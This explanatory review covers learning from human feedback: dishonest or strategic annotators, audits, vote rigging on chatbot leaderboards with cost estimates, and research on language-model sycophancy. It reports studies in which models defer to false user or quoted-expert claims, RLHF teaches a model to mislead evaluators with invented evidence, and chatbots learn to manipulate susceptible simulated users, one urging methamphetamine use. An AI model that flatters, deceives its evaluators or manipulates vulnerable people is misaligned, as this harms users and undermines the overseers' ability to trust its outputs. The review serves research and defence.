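Suppose 70 of 100 editors say that a mushroom is edible and 30 say that it's poisonous. It could be edible and the 30 lying, or poisonous and the 70 lying. The app receives the same reports either way, so any rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. This applies to an average, a median, the Dawid–Skene method and a neural network of any size.

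As with the trust values for comparisons, collecting more reports doesn't help. The operator can assume that most people are honest, which is usually reasonable, but to confirm it she needs evidence from outside the reports, such as a laboratory test of the mushroom. She can also use the result to decide which group to believe about similar mushrooms, as long as each group keeps behaving the same way.

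*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers what a system can still learn when half its data are fake. Even when most of the data are false, the system can often produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. False data that differ only slightly from the honest data can't do much damage. If they differ a lot, they form a separate cluster, which the system can treat as another possible answer.

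A small amount of verified data is then enough to choose from the list. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 4 candidates to 16 should only double it. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that, for a simple family of yes/no rules, verified answers can also make it possible to learn from a crowd with a dishonest majority.

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies a setting with n yes/no questions, where each person answers r of them. Its method needs only a fixed number of known answers to check people against, even when few of them are reliable, but it also needs more than nʳ people. If each editor labels three of 1,000 mushrooms, that is more than a billion editors.

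### Learning from audits when to trust each editor

An audit checks a correction against an answer that doesn't come from the editors. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, preprint, March 2026) describes a system that uses occasional audits to learn where each evaluator is reliable. The system keeps a separate trust model for each evaluator, which predicts from the features of a situation how likely that person's score is to be right. After each audit, it compares the evaluators' scores with the verified answer and updates their trust models. Between audits, it learns from everyone's scores, weighted by predicted trust. It could therefore use the mushroom seller's corrections about boletes while ignoring those about the species she sells.

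Ghasemi and Crowley tested this in a simulation with ten evaluators, who scored a system's choices among five actions. Two were honest. Three told the truth in half of all situations and reversed their scores in the other half. The other five gave every action nearly the top score. Ghasemi and Crowley count the last eight, or 80%, as adversarial. With audits, the system learned to rely on the honest pair and to trust the three who sometimes reversed their scores only where they were truthful. Its accumulated losses levelled off at about 100, while the losses of systems that used the plain scores or their median kept growing, and the system that used the median did worst.

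The test was easier than the 80% figure suggests. Five of the eight adversaries gave every action the same score, so including them in an average couldn't make a bad action look better than a good one. Where the part-time liars were truthful, five evaluators ranked the actions correctly and nobody ranked them wrongly. In the other situations, the liars outnumbered the honest evaluators by only three to two. The evaluators also never changed their habits. The paper describes a comparison with a system that learns from audits alone, which would show how much the unreliable scores add, but its discussion of the results doesn't report how that system did.

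The preprint also includes an attempted formal proof of the two-world argument, but the reports in its two worlds aren't identical. The honest and dishonest evaluators disagree in one world but agree in the other, because there the dishonest evaluators' fixed scores happen to equal the truth. A system could therefore tell the worlds apart by checking for disagreement. The 70-to-30 argument avoids this problem as long as the operator doesn't already know which group is honest. If she knew that the majority was lying, she could reverse its answer.

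In the simulation, auditing less than about 1% of rounds was not enough. Performance improved steeply as that share rose to about 5%, then levelled off. Random audits are inefficient when people lie only about something rare. If the seller's species appears in 1% of photos and the laboratory checks a random 5%, only one photo in 2,000 both shows the species and gets checked. The operator should check a larger share of the photos where a lie would be profitable or deadly, without letting editors predict which ones.

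Ghasemi and Crowley also show that trusting a liar leaves an error that more data won't remove, whereas distrusting an honest evaluator only slows learning. This supports giving new editors' corrections little weight on dangerous species, even if the app trusts them elsewhere.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) considers performance tests and questions with known answers infeasible for a chatbot's anonymous users. An operator can still audit an anonymous user's correction, but the result helps her decide whom to trust only if the user keeps the same account.

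### How to stop sincere people from exaggerating

Suppose five editors honestly rate a mushroom's danger as 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, for an average of 4.4. If the cautious hobbyist who thinks the answer is 6 says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.2, closer to what she wanted. The editor who thinks the answer is 3 may respond by saying 0, which lowers the average to 4.6. That is close to the original average, but two of the five ratings are now false, and the app might learn that expert opinion ranges from "harmless" to "lethal".

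The median removes this incentive. It is 4 whether the hobbyist says 6 or 10. But it is less precise than the average when everyone is honest. If errors follow a normal distribution, a large group needs about 57% more people for its median to be as precise as its average.

People who compare options can't enter an exaggerated number, but they can still misreport which option they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes research showing that standard reward-model training combines disagreeing annotators much as the Borda count does. In a Borda count, voters rank the options and each option earns points for its position. Suppose five editors rank three warnings, A, B and C, with two points for first place and one for second. Three editors rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, so A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B pretend that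 C is better than A, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can benefit from misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the example behind the proof, she disagrees strongly with everyone else and gets her way by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody, including her.

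They also prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof rule may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten annotators. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may both be useless. These are worst cases, and real annotators usually agree about a lot.

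*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies another strategyproof option, random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows her wishes. She gains nothing by lying, because her answer counts only when she alone decides. In the mushroom app, however, the draw could let a vandal choose the label.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, such as detail or caution, and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain. The method is only approximately strategyproof, but the incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator supplies more data, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. The guarantee assumes that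 the system can adjust every feature independently. This may fail in practice, since a mushroom warning, for example, can't be both very short and very detailed.

Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions peer prediction, which rewards people based on how their answers relate to other people's when nobody can check the truth directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that earlier payment schemes for training language models dealt with only one worker at a time, not several who all misreport strategically. A few cents per honest label also wouldn't persuade the mushroom seller if a lie is worth more to her.

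### What each defence stops and costs

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | One person using many accounts | Honest users who value their privacy may leave, and real people can still organise |
| A cap per person | One very active editor dominating the training data | It wastes some of a good editor's work |
| Delay before training | Attacks that someone notices during the wait | The model repeats old mistakes for longer |
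| Quarantine, or testing a retrained copy before release | Damage that the tests can detect | It misses topics that the tests leave out |
| Rollback to an earlier model | Further harm after someone discovers an attack | It can't undo harm that has already happened |
| Audits | False reports by a majority or by a trusted editor | Independent answers cost money, and rare topics need extra checks |
| Limited scope | Harm to other users | Other users don't benefit from good corrections either |

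A cap on corrections per account works only if people can't easily get more accounts. Suppose 100 honest editors each send an app four corrections that label a species "poisonous", 400 in all. A saboteur with ten accounts sends 100 "edible" corrections from each, which makes up 1,000 of the 1,400 labels, or 71%. If the app uses at most five corrections per account, it still uses all 400 honest labels but only 50 of the saboteur's, or 11% of the total.

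To regain a majority, he needs at least 401 labels and therefore 81 accounts. If an account requires only an email address and costs him 10 cents, he pays $8.10. If it requires a phone number and costs $3, he pays $243. If the app verifies that every account belongs to a different person, he has to recruit 80 accomplices.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates the cost of attacking a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena from the number of votes needed, the cap on votes per account and the price of an account. Without defences, an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for software that recognises which model wrote an anonymous answer. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, and found that hundreds of new votes could be enough to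 improve a model's rank. The defences it tested were not strong enough to prevent this.

Fake accounts already seem to dominate at least one open rating system. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public register of ratings for AI agents on three blockchains. The register stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can use another account to do so. The study flagged 59%, 74% and 91% of the reviewers on the three blockchains as probable fakes because their funds came from linked sources. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, so some of them may be real people. When the researchers removed the flagged ratings, many agents had no ratings left.

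If a mushroom app keeps each correction out of training for a week, the operator can use that time to look for bursts of similar corrections from new accounts. The delay should apply only to training, so that urgent warnings still appear at once.

Quarantine works only if the tests can detect poisoning, and the poisoned Zephyr would have passed a general test. Before each release, the operator should test the mushroom app on laboratory-identified photos of every deadly species and its edible lookalikes, and keep those photos out of the training data.

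Deleting the false labels won't remove what the model has already learned from them, so the operator also has to roll the model back. If she retrains the app every week and discovers an attack after five weeks, she has to restore the version from before the attack and retrain it on the honest corrections that have arrived since.

When a correction concerns only the person who made it, the easiest protection is to apply it only to that person. A user with an allergy can mark a species off limits for himself without an identity check. But if he wants to change a deadly species to "edible" for every user, the operator should ask for a laboratory result, however many accounts support the change.

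## Do language models give an expert's correction more weight than a novice's?

An app with user accounts can look up an editor's track record before it weighs a correction, but a chatbot usually has only the words in the conversation. If someone types "I'm a mycologist, and that's not a death cap," the model has no way to check that the person is a mycologist, and a hobbyist can type the same sentence just as easily.

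A user's claim to be an expert is still weak evidence if enough of the people who make it are telling the truth. Suppose 1% of users are mycologists, who are right 90% of the time and always mention their job. The rest are hobbyists, who are right 60% of the time, and 2% of them pretend to be mycologists. About a third of the people who claim to be mycologists are then telling the truth. As a group, the claimants are right 70% of the time, so their corrections should get a weight of 0.85, compared with 2.20 for a verified mycologist and 0.41 for a hobbyist. If hobbyists learn that the claim works and 20% of them start making it, the weight falls to 0.47.

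A model should trust a self-described expert a little more than a novice, but much less than a proven expert. It should also avoid sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's claim more than the evidence warrants.

### Small models that ignored the user's rank

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave exam questions in 57 subjects to seven open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Before each question, they inserted a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B." The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, and the highest rate for any model was 95%.

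The researchers then had the user introduce himself as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. They report that this changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points, although their detailed results show a 7-point gap for one model, Pythia. The other six models agreed with experts about as often as with beginners, or slightly less often.

Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal states, the lists of numbers a model computes from a prompt. In a late layer of Llama 3.1, the average states for the three levels of expertise pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.997 (1 means identical directions). Prompts with an opinion but no self-introduction formed a separate cluster. They conclude that the models don't encode the user's expertise at all. That conclusion may be too strong, because they compared the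 states after a projection that keeps only the largest differences between prompts. The largest was probably whether the prompt contained a self-introduction, and the projection could have removed a smaller difference between levels of expertise.

Another of their experiments suggests that some of these models can distinguish between levels of expertise. When the prompt described the expert in the third person ("they believe..."), agreement fell by 13.6 points on average, but the level of expertise began to affect it. Llama agreed with a third-person beginner 24% of the time and with a third-person expert 35% of the time. The figures for Qwen2.5 were 23% and 34%. Two of the seven models showed no such increase.

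Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a much larger effect in the same Llama model and two others of similar size. They added a wrong hint to medical licensing questions and attributed it to "a person who is" a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The student's hint had almost no effect. The same hint from the physician lowered the models' accuracy from about 60% without a hint to between 15% and 34%.

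### What newer models do with outside sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four much more capable models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took hard multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence to each, endorsing a wrong answer. To make that answer tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. They varied who endorsed the answer but kept the answer itself the same.

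The models followed a wrong answer more often when it came from a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool than when the user offered it as their own belief. The user's belief had more influence than an unnamed friend's opinion. The models also adopted an answer more often when the prompt gave its source's past accuracy as 90% than when it gave 50% or 20%.

In another test, the user and an outside source backed two different wrong answers in the same prompt. The researchers swapped which answer each one backed and varied the sentence order, so that neither could explain the result. When the models changed their answer, they chose the more credible source's answer over the user's, often by a large margin.

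A learning system can be right to follow a good source even when the source turns out to be wrong. Suppose the mushroom app is 80% sure of one species and divides the other 20% evenly among nine alternatives. A source whose errors are spread evenly then names one of the nine. If the source is right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule raises that species from 2% to 65%, so the app should switch. If the source is right only 20% of the time, the species rises to just 5%, and the app should keep its answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct.

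The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader, who cared only about accuracy, would see it. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect in both conditions. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would read the answer and could use that information when it mattered. This is good evidence against flattery aimed at a particular reader, but a habit of agreeing learned during training could persist without an audience.

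### Do the two studies conflict?

Differences between the models may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues used small models, some of which were already several years old. But Joswin and colleagues found a strong effect of rank in a Llama model that Wang and colleagues also used, so age and size can't be the whole explanation.

The studies also differed in what they varied. Wang and colleagues changed what the user claimed about himself, while Shapira and colleagues changed the reliability of someone other than the user. The user in the Shapira tests never claimed to be an expert, so those results don't show that a newer model would accept a user's claim to be a mycologist.

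Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared two kinds of authority in eight models, including GPT-5.4. One prompt attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source." In the other, the user introduced the same answer with "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is." Attributing the answer to the verified source overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers in seven of the models, and in most of those seven it had more influence than the user's claim of expertise. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both prompts, and Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both.

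Other recent work finds that the user's own status has some influence. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that the user's role affected how often models accepted false medical claims, whether the claim came with the question or after the model's answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which a user's apparent authority or certainty made models more sycophantic. The evidence so far suggests that models give a lot of weight to experts whom a user quotes, and less weight, less predictably, to users who claim to be experts themselves.

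That is an odd policy, because a user can invent a quote from an expert as easily as he can pretend to be one. In Shapira and colleagues' conflict test, the sentence about the professor was part of the user's own message, so the models had only the user's word that the professor existed. They also had only the user's word when he reported what a lookup tool had returned, yet his report moved most of the models nearly as much as a real tool result did. Someone trying to get a chatbot to call death caps edible would therefore have a better chance if he cited a made-up textbook than if he claimed a degree he didn't have.

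When a model defers to every quoted expert, a wrong expert also does more harm. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested right and wrong endorsements at several levels of expertise and found that both had more effect as the endorser's rank rose. DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of medical questions correctly without help. A wrong endorsement lowered that by 2 percentage points when the endorser had the lowest rank and by 36 when the endorser had the highest.

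### How a low sycophancy score can hide stubbornness

A model can avoid sycophancy by never changing its mind. Shapira and colleagues checked for this by making half of their set questions that a model had initially got wrong, with the user or a credible source now suggesting the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

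Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 when judged only by the user's suggestions, but neither model came close to separating good corrections from bad ones. Half of the suggestions were right, so a model that accepted all the right ones and none of the wrong ones would accept 50% of them. If the published figures give both halves equal weight, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the right answers from credible sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of the wrong answers from users with no evidence.

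Differences between models could just reflect how confident each one is in its first answer, so the researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy within individual models, for example by instructing them not to be overly agreeable. The instructions mentioned only the user, but the models also became less likely to follow credible sources. The drop in sycophancy and the drop in following credible sources were closely correlated (0.87 in the newer commercial models and 0.90 in two small open ones).

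To find out whether the two behaviours share internal mechanisms, the researchers edited the small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user's unsupported claim. For each parameter w, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if w were zero. The estimate is −w · ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic reply. They protected the parameters that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 remaining parameters with the highest estimates to zero, out of billions.

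On new questions, the share of answers that the user could overturn fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen. Most general abilities hardly changed, and removing 1,000 random parameters of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy. But the edited models also learned less from credible sources that were right. The table gives the average movement in log-odds towards the suggested answer:

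| Suggestion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| A reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the edit reduced the useful movement by 53% and the harmful movement by 35%. In Qwen, it reduced the useful movement by 25% and the harmful movement by 42%. The movement before the edit was also strikingly large. On a question with four options, the log-odds rule would justify a starting value of 5.59 only for someone who answers correctly about 99% of the time, and the user in these tests had offered only an opinion.

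When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 parameters were the same as before. A selection based on plain factual recall shared only about 1% of them. So the two behaviours share some of their mechanism, but much of it may be separate.

Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that developers could reduce a model's deference to users without losing all of its deference to sources. In Qwen3.5, they removed the internal direction most associated with a user's endorsement. Agreement with wrong users fell by 42 points, while agreement with wrong sources fell by only 11. When they removed the direction for sources instead, agreement with wrong users fell by 17 points and agreement with wrong sources fell by 70. But this part of their study tested only wrong claims, so it doesn't show whether the edited model would still accept a valid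 correction.

### When the user keeps insisting

Suppose a hobbyist tells a chatbot that a mushroom is edible, then repeats it five times. His first statement has a weight of 0.41, and the repetitions should add nothing because they come from the same person looking at the same photo. A model that counted each one as new evidence would give his claim a total weight of about 2.43, enough for him alone to outweigh the mycologist.

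Some models change their answers even when the user supplies no evidence. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false.

Models also become more likely to abandon a correct position as pushback continues. In *SPINE* (2026), the rate rose with the number of turns in every model. *FIGS* (2026) found that 94% of the sycophantic failures its judge cited came after the model's first reply. A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed nearly all of them, although the conversations had five user turns, so an even spread would have put 80% of failures after that reply.

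Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the two commercial models with the lowest collapse rates in SPINE, but it accepted 78% of users' suggestions in Shapira and colleagues' test. The tests differed in content as well as length; SPINE used false assumptions and unethical requests, while Shapira and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions to be answered with a single letter. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven leading models and found that such details matter. The models' ranking when users asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when users only challenged them. When pressed, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without writing out any reasoning.

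Reading a model's reasoning can help show whether a correction persuaded it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models over eight turns of pushback. In the most common failure among the strong models, the written reasoning stayed correct while the final answer changed to a wrong one. A developer who saw only the final answers might conclude that the user had persuaded the model.

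### What a good test measures

A test has to include right corrections as well as wrong ones, and report the two results separately. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, did this with medical questions. The model first had to choose between a wrong diagnosis and "none of the above." If it correctly chose the latter, the researchers offered another option, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and asked whether it wanted to switch. These are some of their results on questions based on the US medical licensing exam, with the average of the two rates added:

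| Model | Right suggestions adopted | Wrong suggestions adopted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 4% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 15% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 50% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3 would look alike if measured only by how often they switched answers, but GPT-5.2 nearly always distinguished good suggestions from bad ones, while Qwen 3 did about as well as chance. By the same measure, the smaller Llama would look the least sycophantic of the five models, even though it rejected half of the correct answers suggested to it.

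Even GPT-5.2 did less well on the other two sets of medical questions, where it adopted about 20% of the wrong suggestions. When no offered diagnosis was right and the researchers kept suggesting new ones, it chose "none of the above" and kept that answer to the end in only 49% to 70% of cases, depending on the set. A worried patient could produce much the same sequence by asking about one disease after another.

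Results also depend on the questions asked. In *Why LLMs Give In*, sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between models. Models accepted false claims about epidemiology and risk factors 16.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% in other categories. A chatbot that rejects false claims about common edible mushrooms may still accept one about a rare, deadly species.

The test should then repeat each right and wrong correction with increasing levels of support: a bare "are you sure?", a user's opinion, a claimed degree, a quoted expert, and a real tool result. The model should adopt corrections more often as the evidence gets stronger. If it responds equally to a novice and to a source that has been right 90% of the time, it is ignoring useful information, even if its overall score is low.

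Tests of how models weigh corrections should vary the supporting argument separately from the corrector's expertise. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) added wrong suggestions to counterintuitive probability problems. A bare wrong answer lowered accuracy by 11% on average, and a fallacious argument written by the researchers lowered it by 7%, but a wrong solution taken from another language model lowered it by 34%. A novice can now get such an argument from a chatbot in seconds, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of expertise. However, the model can check an argument itself, which it cannot do with a degree.

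Ideally, a test would also measure how far the model's confidence moves. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' stated probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule. Some models updated too little on evidence, and social pressure happened to push them closer to the right probability. This would look like an improvement if a test checked only the final probability, even though the same model would also move when a user had no evidence.

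The operator of a mushroom chatbot could test each user on a set of photos and put the score in the model's instructions, which users can't edit. The model could then rely on "this user has identified 180 of 200 test photos correctly" and ignore "I'm a mycologist." She would have to test whether the model does this, because Shapira and colleagues stated an accuracy only for outside sources, never for the user.

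## What does human feedback do to the model and to the people who give it?

Training a model on people's corrections affects everyone who uses it later. To check whether the corrections improved the model, developers can measure how satisfied users are, how often the model agrees with the people who correct it, or how often it is right on an independent test. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose hobbyists using a mushroom identification app keep relabelling a poisonous lookalike as "edible", and the app learns to do the same. The app now agrees with the hobbyists more often, and they probably like it better, but laboratory tests would show that it makes more mistakes.

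### Robots that learn from interventions

The clearest benefits of human feedback are in robotics, where it is easy to check whether a task succeeded. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person watches a robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. The tasks included fitting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and threading a timing belt over pulleys.

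Before practice starts, an operator usually records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The operator also spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure. The researchers use these examples to train a classifier that recognises a finished task from camera images. The robot then gets a reward only for finishing the task. The corrections give the robot better actions to try, and the reward determines which ones it keeps.

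HIL-SERL also gives corrections extra weight. It stores both the robot's and the person's steps in a main memory, and stores the person's steps again in a second memory that starts out with the demonstrations. Each training batch takes half its examples from each memory. If the main memory holds 45,000 steps and the second holds 5,000, a person's step comes up ten times as often as one of the robot's.

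Training took one to two and a half hours for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt. The robot then succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task and in all ten attempts at the whole shelf. Even with a perfect score in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. A robot that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of attempts on average. On most tasks it had as many practice episodes as the first robot and a similar number of corrections, so the difference came from how the two robots used them.

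The researchers also tried replacing the corrections with 200 demonstrations. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the car dashboard task. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, where interventions are impractical. Short, specific corrections worked best, while long takeovers that ended in success could make the robot overestimate its chances and destabilise training.

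Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has used corrections on longer jobs. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. During training, each of the robot's actions is labelled "positive" or "negative", depending on how much better it turned out than the second network predicted. The model learns from both positive and negative actions, with their labels attached, and is given the "positive" label when the robot is put to use.

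For espresso and varied laundry, adding data from the robot's own attempts and from corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with interventions. Successes per hour doubled, and the robot folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the time limit. But T-shirt folding also improved over two rounds without corrections, to a success rate above 90%. The gains on boxes came from practice and corrections together, so they don't show how much the corrections added. HIL-SERL's test without corrections is better evidence of their effect.

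Skilled operators supplied the corrections in both projects, and the experiments compared training methods, not experts with novices. Physical Intelligence's method depends on skill because it marks every human correction "positive" whatever the second network predicts, so a novice's clumsy grab would get that label too. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they also say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. HIL-SERL should work better with novices, since a bad correction that ends in failure earns no reward, but this would need testing.

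People may be able to give a robot useful feedback without knowing how to steer it. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. A classifier estimated the probability that each recording showed a perceived error, and a simulated robot arm earned more reward when that probability was low. Late in training, the arm completed 39% of its attempts to move a can past obstacles. It completed none with a simple reward for success and a penalty for collisions, and 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from this noisy signal, but not yet that a bystander could teach one, because the researchers replayed old recordings and nobody watched the simulated arm.

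### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers rarely have a clear test of success, so they rely more on people's approval. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered people, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

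OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the votes probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

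OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the signals, but a made-up example shows how adding a signal with less weight than the primary one can change which answer wins. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while users' votes give them 0 and 3. If the votes count for a fifth as much as the primary signal, the honest answer wins by 2 to 1.6. If they count for half as much, the flattering answer wins by 2.5 to 2.

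Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable test results and later called that the wrong decision. It also promised to block future releases over concerns like the testers', even when A/B tests look good.

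The A/B test measured user satisfaction, which a model can raise by flattering people. Adding more users wouldn't have corrected for this, because users share a bias toward agreement. The expert testers had noticed something the test couldn't measure, but they had no authority to stop the release. This evidence comes from one company's early assessment of its own mistake, however, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs votes from that of the other changes.

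### What rewarding approval had already taught models

Researchers had found the same weakness in human comparisons before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed people's choices between chatbot answers and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 chatbot on questions from users who held common misconceptions. It scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a true answer with no explanation 95% of the time. True answers that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than sycophantic ones, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

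A person who doesn't want flattery can still reward a wrong answer that is hard to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts or its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

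The trained model learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Its faulty programs contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. The evaluators acted in good faith, and a developer who tracked only their approval would have reported progress.

Feedback can also teach a model to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up votes from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and exploit them while behaving well with everyone else. One chatbot told a fictional recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through his week.

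A developer could easily miss this behavior. If a chatbot harms only the 2% of users who are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. The average satisfaction score could also be excellent, since the manipulated users give a thumbs-up too. But a language model played the users in these experiments, so the results show what a training method can teach a chatbot, not how often feedback from real users has this effect.

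### Is preference data the main cause of sycophancy?

These findings made human preferences the usual explanation for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each main stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. It then learns to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and finally trains on comparisons between answers. If the comparisons were the main cause of sycophancy, it should rise sharply in that last stage.

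The researchers measured sycophancy in three ways. A rebuttal test counted how often a model abandoned a right answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user objected. An opinion test counted how often it sided with a view that the user had stated. An advice test counted how often it protected the user's self-image, for example by accepting a doubtful premise. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

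| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After comparisons | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
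| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

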